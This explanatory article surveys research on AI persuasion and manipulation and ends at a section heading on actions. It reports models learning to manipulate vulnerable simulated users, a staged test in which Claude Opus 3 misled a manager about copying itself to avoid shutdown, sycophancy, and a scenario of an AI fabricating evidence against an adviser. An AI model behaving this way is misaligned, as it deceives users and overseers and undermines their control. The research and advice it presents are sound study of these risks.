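# Precautions against superhuman AI persuasion: using chatbots, taking up new models, and policy

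## What AI persuasion means and how it is measured

AI persuasion is influence by an artificial intelligence (AI) system on what a person believes or does. The most relevant systems here are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. People consult them about health, money, work and politics, and the answers can change their opinions even if no one intended that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, hundreds of millions of people now interact with AI-generated content every day, and much of the resulting influence is harmless or beneficial.

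Worry about AI persuasion has grown as the systems have improved. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did. Such research lags behind the technology, because the team collected its conversations between October 2025 and May 2026 and developers have released newer models since. People who want to limit AI's influence therefore have to act on incomplete knowledge. A voter might stop asking a chatbot about candidates, an employer might keep certain decisions away from AI advice, and a government might require developers to test for manipulation. Whether such steps are worthwhile depends on what the influence consists of, where it comes from and how well anyone can measure it.

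### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. The term covers rational persuasion and manipulation, but not coercion, which uses means such as threats, or exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances.

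A phone company's chatbot that gets a customer to renew a contract has persuaded the customer, whatever means it used. If it compared the renewal price with rival companies' prices, it used rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Falsely claiming that the offer would expire at midnight would be manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. A chatbot could therefore manipulate the customer without saying anything untrue, for example by dwelling on their fear of being unreachable in an emergency.

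The definitions are broader than everyday usage in that they also count reinforcing a belief, so a chatbot that strengthens an opinion its user already held has persuaded that user. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, only for the honest kind, in which people get reasons they can inspect and reject.

Definitions also differ over intent. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) leaves it out on purpose. One of the paper's cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who talked at length with the company's conversational model, LaMDA, in 2022 and came to believe that it was sentient, though Google had never wanted the model to convince him of that. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the 2024 definitions but describes manipulation as deliberately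 getting around a person's capacity to reason. The definition without intent is more practical for someone deciding how to use a chatbot, because users can't inspect a model's intentions and a bad decision does the same harm whether or not the model intended it.

Real conversations are rarely all legitimate influence or all manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Selective use of true facts is even harder to classify, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

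Honest persuasion can also lead to bad results. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which manipulation does to a person's autonomy even when nothing else goes wrong, from outcome harm, which follows from what the person then does. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but sound arguments can still lead someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child they don't know is allergic to an ingredient. A precaution that filtered out every manipulative sentence would not prevent such errors.

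### Three sources of unwanted influence

Sometimes a person or company uses a model to persuade others, so the model is following the wishes of someone other than the person reading its messages. Fraudsters use models to write messages that coax people into sending money or passwords, and political groups can use models to spread extremist views. Commercial uses may look innocent. Burtell and Woodside imagine a user who asks a virtual romantic partner where to get dinner and is given the name of a restaurant that paid to be mentioned.

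A model can also learn to influence people through training, without an outside party directing it. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to earn higher ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters make mistakes, and Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, raise the possibility that they approve wrong answers written in an authoritative tone. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, is a familiar result of such training.

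In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models directly on the approval of simulated users, the equivalent of thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not show how often commercial chatbots do anything similar. But it does weaken the reassurance people can take from their own sensible conversations, since the same model may treat a more susceptible user differently.

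The last possibility is that a model pursues its own aims and persuades people in order to protect those aims. Carroll and colleagues point to evidence that a model can score perfectly in the situations it was trained on and still pursue a different goal in unfamiliar ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces part of a staged test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 3. Researchers instructed the model to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting it would be shut down and replaced. When a supposed manager asked how a copy of it had ended up on another server, the model wrote in its private notes that it should be vague, and replied that it was not sure how that could have happened. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the test is evidence that a model can mislead its overseers, but much weaker evidence that one would develop a motive to do so on its own.

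A defence against one source of AI persuasion may give no protection against the others. Finding out who runs a chatbot helps against a scammer, but not against flattery that a reputable developer accidentally trained into its product. The people most exposed to a model with its own aims may be the staff who supervise it.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for closing a town's high street to cars. They recruit 1,000 residents and ask each one to rate agreement with the closure from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns half of them to talk for ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for the closure. The other half, the control group, talk with a chatbot about cooking. Afterwards everyone rates the closure again. The numbers below are invented.

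| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 46 | 57 | +11 |
| Control conversation | 46 | 48 | +2 |

The effect of the persuasion is the difference between the two changes, 11 − 2 = 9 percentage points, where a percentage point is one unit on the 0 to 100 scale. The subtraction accounts for the small drift in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice, even if nobody has argued with them. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation. The 9 points are an average. Everyone might have moved by 9 points, or one resident in ten by 90 and the rest not at all, so the result does not mean that 9% of the residents changed sides.

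Hackenburg and colleagues followed this pattern with ten British policy questions. They measured each attitude as the average of three 0 to 100 ratings, and the persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants were not told whether their partner was a human or a machine. The team preregistered its experiments, publicly committing to its hypotheses and analysis before the data came in so that it could not search for a flattering result afterwards.

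Effects from different studies are hard to compare, mainly because control groups differ. In one experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), the control group watched a video on an unrelated subject. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side of the question, so their figures measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. If the control group in the invented town had read cards in favour of the closure and moved by 6 points, the same chatbot would have scored 5 instead of 9.

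Researchers also choose what counts as being persuaded. Ratings are easy to collect, but people can change their rating and then act as before. So Akbulut and colleagues followed the ratings with tasks in which participants could commit to an action or put money behind their view, and Hackenburg and colleagues let participants in one experiment give away some or all of a £1 bonus.

Two substitutes for such experiments may mislead. One is to ask people how persuasive a text seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such judgements to assess its 2024 model o1, because a message's perceived persuasiveness rarely matches its actual effect. The other is to count manipulative tactics in a model's output. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used such tactics did not consistently predict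 how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. A developer's report of few manipulative phrases is therefore weak evidence that its model has little influence.

### Four tiers of persuasive ability

An effect in percentage points still leaves open how good a persuader the system is overall. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, proposes four tiers and calls them crude:

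1. Median human level, the ability of an ordinary person.
2. Median professional level, measured on the professional's own task: a salesperson making sales, or a diplomat in a negotiation.
3. Peak human level, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, or Bill Clinton in political conversation face to face.
4. Superhuman level, meaningfully better than the best humans in several important dimensions.

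The definition of superhuman persuasion requires superiority in several abilities. Linch includes building relationships, capturing attention, shaping preferences and swaying large groups of people, as well as winning an argument. An AI system that beats experts in typed conversation therefore doesn't meet the definition on that basis alone.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their contest tested persuasion in a particular setting. The persuaders exchanged text messages with strangers, who were survey participants who had chosen to take part. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the team disabled copying and pasting, which may have slowed persuaders who would normally paste in prepared answers. The debaters included four world champions of competitive debating, but the team notes that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better.

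An experiment can also place a system too low. Linch points out that practical and ethical limits prevent researchers from testing everything a model can do. For example, a university will not normally let a chatbot invent a traumatic past to win a stranger's sympathy, but a fraudster could. A system that beats experts in the laboratory could therefore belong to more than one tier, so readers need to check what "superhuman" means wherever it appears. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls frontier systems superhuman "on paper" based on laboratory studies, but argues that those results have not carried over to the world. A system with that record would not have reached the top tier of Linch's scale.

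### Exposure and precaution

Chen and colleagues, following the political scientist John Zaller, divide persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message and then accept it. Experiments pay participants to receive the message. Outside experiments, campaigns spend heavily to get people's attention, and most messages fail at this first step.

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the first step usually decides the total. As a rough formula,

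total influence = number of people exposed × average effect per person.

A message that moves 1,000 readers by 9 points each produces 9,000 points of change in total, while a less persuasive one that moves 100,000 readers by 2 points each produces 200,000. Tappin claims that, in practice, widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

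A person's exposure is how often, for how long and on what subjects they talk with an AI system that could influence them. Hackenburg and colleagues list it as an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect of the first, so it is not yet known whether halving the hours would halve the influence. Exposure is still the part that a user controls most directly. Most precautions reduce it by keeping some subjects out of the conversation, shortening the conversation, or waiting before taking up a new model. Others, such as warnings and training, instead try to make people harder to convince.

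These measures are precautionary because people take them before they know how large the harm is. El-Sayed and colleagues think this is unavoidable for AI persuasion, because humans cannot review the vast number of conversations in which it might occur. But acting early means accepting known drawbacks for an unknown benefit, so the drawbacks need as much scrutiny as the danger. Even a small risk can justify spending half an hour reading a candidate's own programme before asking a chatbot about it, but it would take a much larger risk to justify giving up chatbots and losing all the help they provide. Developers face the same trade-off when they train a model to avoid influencing anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that efforts to minimise manipulation could make AI systems less useful, for instance as educational tools.

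## Arguments for and against keeping a distance from chatbots

As early as 2021, writers on AI risk proposed that people limit their time with AI systems, well before anyone had compared chatbots with professional persuaders. The advice is therefore based mostly on reasoning about how influence works, and some of the arguments are much stronger than others.

### The argument from time spent

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) begins with evidence that mass persuasion works poorly. Political canvassing in the US seems to have little or no effect, and only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. Studies that detected an effect of propaganda or misinformation found a small one, for instance 1 or 2 percentage points of vote share. But in many of those studies, people had seen only a few minutes of television a week. People spend far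 more time with friends and partners, and Barnes thinks these relationships probably change their views much more, though good data are hard to find.

Barnes infers that a shortage of personal time limits persuasion. A campaign can't give every voter a companion who listens for hours each week and answers every doubt, because it would need nearly as many companions as voters. Software removes that limit, so an AI system no more persuasive than a charismatic friend could still change opinions on a large scale if enough people talked to it for long enough.

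Companies that sell timeshares, which are shares in holiday properties, rely on the same principle. They offer a free trip to people who agree to spend several hours with a salesperson. Many guests arrive determined not to buy, but the offer would lose money if none of them changed their minds.

The salesperson, though, steers every hour towards one outcome. Hours with a chatbot have the same cumulative effect only if it pushes in a consistent direction. An assistant that argued for cycling to work on Monday and against it on Tuesday might leave its user roughly where they began. Sycophancy does push consistently, and Barnes expects it to leave each user more settled in their existing opinions.

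Barnes argues that the influence also doesn't have to be permanent, because it is enough for a person to trust the system above other sources of advice and to come back before the effect wears off. Barnes put probabilities on three kinds of system that might achieve something like this.

| System | What would happen to about half its users | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | After talking as long as they like to an AI they know may be lying, they trust it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
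| Companion | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They turn to it on questions they can't check themselves, and let it filter their news | 30% |

Each percentage is the chance that about $100 million of dedicated effort would make the system technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. The chance that it would ever become possible could be much higher. Barnes calls the figures "very made-up numbers", so they are best read as a ranking.

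At $20 an hour, a $100 million budget would buy 5 million hours of conversation, or 30 million ten-minute chats. Paid participants would report their opinions after each chat, and a developer could train a model on those reports. Barnes also points out a flaw in this plan, since opinions reported straight after a chat may not last.

Part of Barnes's analysis is out of date. Barnes knew of no scalable way to change political beliefs in very short interactions, but AI systems have since out-persuaded human experts in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included 18,978 conversations according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*. Short conversations are therefore more of a concern than Barnes assumed. The advice to cut down on hours, however, depends on whether influence keeps building over months, which this result does not settle.

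### Usefulness, memory and self-persuasion

One objection to keeping a distance is that chatbots are too useful to give up. Blair (2025), in *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops*, takes the danger seriously but still uses large language models (LLMs). Blair worries about capable people who treat a chatbot as an extension of their own mind. The more thinking they hand over, the more chances a deceptive model has to mislead them. For instance, it could talk more about one part of a project so that they neglect another, or do some tasks badly on purpose.

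A reader replied to Blair with the stricter rule of never talking to a language model for any reason. The reader gave no argument for it, and only wanted people deciding how much to use chatbots to remember that they could choose not to use them at all. Blair answered that someone so worried should also avoid people who talk to chatbots, since those people could pass the influence on. Blair thought chatbots' help with AI safety research was worth the risk for the time being, but called this a bet that not everyone should make.

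Blair also named a limit, expecting to become suspicious of models at around the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Another reader compared this to the frog that feels fine until the water boils, and asked Blair to reconsider in a couple of months. Blair did, and concluded that the danger was getting closer but that models were still too stupid for meaningful deception. Yet another reader noticed a problem with personal limits like this one: by the time people have to decide whether to stop, a stronger model may already be influencing them. A friend who uses chatbots less would be a better judge of when to stop.

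Another objection is that a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations can't return to last week's argument as a human persuader can, so spending more hours with it would not seem to increase its influence. This objection was stronger when fewer chatbots had a memory. Zeller (2026), in *How to Outsmart an AI*, a guide in the magazine *Skeptic*, points out that conversational AI can already carry information over from earlier conversations and could respond to a failed argument by trying another.

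Switching memory off removes some of this tailoring, but not a slant that the model has with everybody. A model that always plays down the risks of borrowing money can repeat the same reassurance in fifty separate conversations without any record of the earlier ones, which the user still remembers.

Some users may also largely persuade themselves. Ouija board players can badly frighten themselves with messages their own hands spelled out. Similarly, a chatbot that matches its user's mood can reflect their fears or fantasies back to them, which would explain some of the delusions reported among heavy users even if the model intended nothing. Whichever explanation is right, someone who finds a chatbot's replies frightening and can't treat them as pretend should stop using it for a while. This advice is less likely to help users who enjoy the conversation, because nothing prompts them to stop.

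Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, asks how many hours of AI chatting a day would be a "safe dose". His impression is that the latest systems are less inclined to brainwash people but probably better at it when they are inclined to. The argument from time is a reason to prefer fewer hours, but it doesn't establish the number at which chatting stops being worthwhile.

### Persuasion that benefits the user

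In the timeshare example, the persuader works against the other person's interests. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, thinks most real persuasion is different, because the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is good for them and show them true evidence that it is. If that action also benefits the persuader, the persuader doesn't need trickery.

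Binder compares such a persuader to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares and earns the difference between the two prices. The firm produces nothing tangible, but its customers benefit because sellers don't have to wait for a buyer. Someone who knows what many people want can arrange favours among them in the same way.

The example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate before he became president. The leader's job carried almost no formal authority, and the two previous holders had lost their Senate seats. Seniority largely decided who sat on which committee, so many senators had seats that suited them badly. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as open to trade and persuaded senators to swap. Many disliked and distrusted him, but they knew he had got them the seats they wanted and might not help again if they displeased him.

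An AI system that kept track of what millions of people wanted could find far more deals than Johnson did. Users on guard against false claims and emotional pressure would notice nothing wrong, because each deal would be fine on its own. Binder worries that each deal would also give the AI, or the company behind it, a little more power.

A bargain that is good for each person can be bad for everybody. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a million people can each gain £100 by letting an AI system arrange their affairs, but each acceptance adds to the system's power and so costs every one of the million a tenth of a penny. If everyone accepts, each person gains £100 and loses £1,000.

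- One person who accepts gains £100 and personally bears £0.001 of the cost of doing so.
- If everyone accepts, each person bears 1,000,000 × £0.001 = £1,000 and ends up £900 worse off.
- One person who refuses while the others accept still loses almost exactly £1,000, and goes without the £100.

Keeping away from chatbots is useless against this kind of influence unless a great many people do it together. Competition might help, since rival systems would have to offer users better terms, and a user could have a personal AI compare the offers. Binder doubts that the rivals would stay evenly matched, because a system that found slightly better deals could use the proceeds to get further ahead.

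Johnson is an imperfect model for a persuasive chatbot. He held a post that only one person could hold at a time, whereas most users can change chatbots in a minute. He also cajoled and harassed senators, as Binder acknowledges, so his success didn't come only from good offers. And Binder doesn't estimate how many profitable deals a clever enough negotiator could find, although there would have to be many for this method alone to make AI superhumanly persuasive.

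### Trust that users have reason to give

A chatbot's record of good advice can make it more persuasive. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI outperforms people at every remote job and a politician relies on an AI adviser. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, but has listened to it since the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs.

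Later the AI falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. The accusation seems well supported. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think-tank report criticizes the adviser's record, and emails from voters demand action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. All of this evidence comes, directly or indirectly, from the same AI. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments available.

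The politician never sees anything that looks like a sales pitch. Similarly, in Barnes's assistant scenario, a user comes to trust a system through its answers to questions they can check, then extends that trust to its answers on questions they can't.

A sensible person might stop checking a chatbot's answers because finding each mistake takes so long. If an assistant gives 1,000 answers in a year and ten are wrong, checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or nearly 17 hours for every mistake found. If one of the 1,000 is a deliberate lie, checking 50 at random would take about eight hours and have a 5% chance of catching it. That time would be better spent checking the few answers that could harm the user's finances, health or friendships.

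People can miss the flaw in a chatbot's argument even when they look hard for it. Blair asked an OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, for deceptive arguments about machine learning, Blair's own field. After some prompting, it produced one on a theoretical topic Blair knew only slightly. Blair could not find the flaw, despite knowing there was one and having a hint about where it was. The model failed to deceive Blair on topics Blair knew very well. This was one person's trial of one model, which has long since had successors, but it suggests a problem for anyone who plans to rely on their own judgement, because people mostly ask for help with things they don't know well.

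The essay about the politician also responds to the hope that the truth will come out anyway, by recalling how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. That comparison is loose, because the executives had a financial stake in the false belief and most chatbot users don't. The point about competition between people is more convincing. A politician who double-checks everything works more slowly than a rival who trusts the AI, and this disadvantage grows as the advice gets better. Other AI systems might expose the lie, but only if they had the motive and the access. Even then, a user who saw two brilliant advisers contradict each other might just believe whichever one they preferred.

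The scenario is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes an AI that is trying hard to make people believe particular falsehoods, and it covers surprising but possible claims, like the one about the adviser, rather than absurd ones such as 1 + 1 = 3. Readers who don't accept all of it can still take the practical lesson that agreement between a colleague, a report and a website is weak confirmation if all three relied on the same chatbot.

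### Reasons to doubt the danger

The economist Bryan Caplan expressed scepticism about superhuman persuasion on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023. He said that not even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "Words don't work that way." The host, Rob Wiblin, agreed.

Some people who worry about AI persuasion agree. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, a list of possible defences, opens with Caplan's remark and broadly accepts it, with reservations about stranger inputs such as arbitrary strings of symbols or five seconds of unrestricted audio. The list then assumes that persuasion has to be gradual. Caplan was talking about a very short message and a very extreme act, so his remark is a good answer to stories in which a machine takes over a mind with a single sentence. It does little to answer the argument from time,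 which is about fairly ordinary changes of opinion over many ordinary conversations.

Evolution gives a stronger reason for doubt. Our ancestors probably did better if they could manipulate others and resist manipulation, so Barnes wouldn't expect human minds to have many easy weaknesses left. Deliberate attempts to find some, such as MKUltra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, have had little success, although Barnes's impression is that MKUltra was not run with much care. In 80,000 Hours' *Bonus: AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier also says that even a superhuman AI would not be that persuasive.

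In the discussion below *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on how an AI might gain political power, one commenter expects AI to surpass people at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion, because persuasion, unlike mathematics, has long mattered to human reproduction. The commenter then partly withdraws the prediction, since language models already write good legal arguments and posts for a forum where people invite others to change their view. Another participant objects that such forums attract people who expect a reasoned debate, and that winning one takes different skills from raw persuasion.

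Barnes argues from evolution only that people should be hard to sway in important ways through short interactions with parties they don't trust. This applies to a stranger's chatbot in an advertisement, but not to an assistant that has given good advice every day for a year. Human defences also developed against human persuaders, who get tired and have other people to see. Zeller notes that an AI system can keep conversations going around the clock with enormous numbers of people. The evolutionary argument is therefore a fair reason not to panic about a single chat, but it offers little reassurance about a chatbot that someone treats as a companion or trusted adviser.

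Society might also adapt. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a debate with a friend who held that people notice new tricks and push back, unlike a computer, which can be hacked in an instant. The essay's reply is that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon won enormous power despite any such resistance. These cases show that societies can fail to push back in time, especially in a crisis, but they are weak evidence of how likely a chatbot is to mislead an ordinary user. The friend's argument also applies only to tricks that people notice, and the politician with the slandered adviser does not notice the manipulation.

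The sceptics can also point to earlier false alarms. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing hidden messages on a cinema screen had raised sales of Coca-Cola, but he later admitted that he had made the result up. Barnes thinks that people who predicted a general decline in public reasoning have mostly been wrong, and that social media, for example, probably doesn't increase polarisation. Barnes therefore wants stronger evidence than usual before treating AI persuasion as a serious problem, and thinks it is perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems that escape human control. Barnes still considers it worth some effort if the remedies are reasonably practical.

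### Advice to individual users

Few people have written down what an individual should do about superhuman AI persuasion. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* cites one earlier attempt, by Kori in 2025, and otherwise credits fiction with most of the thinking on how to deal with a superhuman persuader. Its proposals are mainly for AI developers, but several would also work for individuals at home. Blair writes for individual users and admits a weakness in each recommendation.

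| Advice | Where it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Take a break of an hour after each hour of use | *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* | The figures have no experiment behind them |
| Write down beforehand how the conversation might change your mind, and review any other change with extra care | Blair | A model can still steer you among the outcomes you expected |
| Prefer actions that are cheap to undo | Blair | It can stop you from taking an irreversible step that would be right |
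| Ask for specific claims with explicit reasons | Blair | You never see how the options you rejected would have turned out |
| Consult models from different developers and look at where they disagree | Blair | They may mislead in the same way, or the most compelling false argument may win |
| Try a small, trusted model first when the task is simple | Blair | Such a model is not secure, only less likely to deceive strategically |
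| Have a weaker model rephrase the answers | *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* | Either the harmful message survives or useful content gets lost |
| Stay with text before moving on to images, voice or video | *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* | Text alone can persuade |

Writing down beforehand which views a conversation might change is easier than it sounds. Someone who wants help choosing between two flats might note that the conversation could change their view of the rent, the commute or the neighbourhood. If they come away wanting to leave their partner, which is well outside the list, they should go over the reasoning again before acting. The note also gives them a place to stop, because they have no reason to keep talking once they have answers about the flats.

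Blair's rule about reversible actions applies even when two suggestions seem equally well argued. Advice to buy a house needs a lot of scrutiny, while advice to go for a walk needs little because a bad walk wastes only half an hour. Unlike a limit on hours, this rule focuses scrutiny on the advice where a mistake would do the most harm, and it doesn't restrict other chatbot use.

Two sources support turning memory off, though neither was written with home users in mind. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* recommends that advanced models keep no long-term memory of the staff who test them, and the essay about the politician warns against large memory stores that many copies of an AI share across a government. For home users, a chatbot that forgets their allergies or half-finished project is less helpful. A reasonable compromise would be to leave memory on for practical work and turn it off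 for politics, money and relationships.

One of Blair's readers adds that people should avoid companion sites such as Character.AI, because the reader suspects that operators tune the models to keep users talking. The reader had no proof of this and doubted reports that users spend two hours a day there. Still, the advice follows directly from the argument from time, since a conversation with a companion has no task to finish and so no obvious stopping point.

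Checking a chatbot's claims elsewhere is the most familiar advice, and Zeller is hopeful that the ordinary tools of sceptical thinking will work against AI manipulation as they do against fortune tellers and fraudsters. The advice needs some adjustment for chatbots, because a second chatbot, or a friend who has just asked one, may only repeat the first answer. A doctor's examination or the text of a contract provides information that didn't come from a model.

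The measures in the table, the advice on memory and the warning about companion sites are supported only by argument. Their sources report no trials of whether any of them protects people from a persuasive AI. Such trials are difficult partly because, as *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* explains, researchers have no easy access to a superhuman persuader, and the best human ones would probably charge too much. The paper suggests training a strong model to steer conversations with a weaker one, which stands in for the human, and then seeing which defences work. But the strong model would probably learn odd inputs that confuse the weaker model and would mean nothing to a person, so a defence that passed this test could still fail in a long and friendly conversation.

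## Experiments on how strongly AI persuades

Researchers have measured how strongly AI persuades people much more thoroughly than they have tested any precaution people can take on their own. The experiments still help in choosing precautions, because several changed one feature of the conversation at a time, such as the length of the AI's messages or what the AI knew about the person. If a feature doesn't affect how persuasive the AI is, there is little reason to give up something useful to avoid it.

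In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model which side to argue. The results therefore show how persuasive a chatbot can be when a campaign, a company or a fraudster gives it a goal. They probably overstate the influence of an ordinary assistant that nobody has told to persuade people.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. Three measured opinions on British policy and the fourth measured donations. The AI persuaders were models from four developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the policy experiments, the researchers told the models to supply plenty of information, because earlier work had found that approach the most effective.

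The team sought out skilled human opponents for the AI. It held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each of these groups won £1,000.

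| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The two figures in each row add up to about 12.9 points, which is the AI's effect compared with the control group. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

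Averages could hide a few very persuasive people, so the team also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The largest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's.

Practice against the AI did not help much either. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

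### Holding the AI to human length and speed

The second experiment also tested an AI restricted to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, and this test matters most for precautions. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each one, while the AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted version wrote messages of about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before sending them.

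The handicapped AI did no better than the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The conversations had almost as many turns as before, but the AI's total output fell from roughly 1,900 words to 350, and the fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

The capped AI still persuaded people, so short answers are not necessarily safe. It matched the coached debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points compared with the control group. The cap reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points out of nearly 14, or about 30%. This removed the AI's advantage over expert debaters, who are already more persuasive than most people one meets.

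The test also made the AI's messages shorter and slower at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. Shorter messages contain fewer claims, but a minute and a half of waiting also gives people time to think of objections. The team suggests that the AI's long, rapid messages may leave less opportunity for this. If much of the benefit came from the waiting, a user who asked for brief answers and read them at the usual pace would get only part of it.

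This experiment is the best support for asking a chatbot to keep its answers short, but the support is indirect. The researchers, not the participants, imposed the cap on answer length, the model was trying to persuade, and a conversation could not go beyond ten turns. At home, someone who gets a 55-word answer about pensions may ask four more questions and end up reading as much as before. Asking for short answers is still reasonable and takes little effort.

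### The number of claims, true or false

Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Once claim density was taken into account, it made no clear difference whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

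The same pattern had appeared in a larger study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Telling a model simply to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values moved them less than the simple instruction did.

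In that study, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. At that rate, removing 25 claims should have lowered the capped AI's persuasion by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2, probably because later claims add less than earlier ones. If so, halving a long answer may reduce persuasion less than a user hopes, and most of the benefit would come from cutting it to a handful of claims.

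It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items. Reminding oneself that a longer list isn't necessarily a stronger case would help much only if this last explanation is right.

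In the contest with experts, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

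Instructing a model to use more facts can also make it less accurate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, GPT-4o's accuracy in the 2025 study fell from roughly 80% to 60% when its instructions favoured facts over tactics such as storytelling. David Rand, one of the researchers, explains that a model asked for enough facts eventually runs out of good ones. Accuracy varies widely between models, though, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders in the contest with experts.

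A chatbot's apparent honesty is therefore very weak evidence that its claims are accurate, so the user has to look them up. At two minutes each, checking the 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation would take about an hour and a quarter, while checking 12 would take 24 minutes. This is another argument for short answers, even if they turn out to be just as persuasive as long ones.

### From opinions to actions

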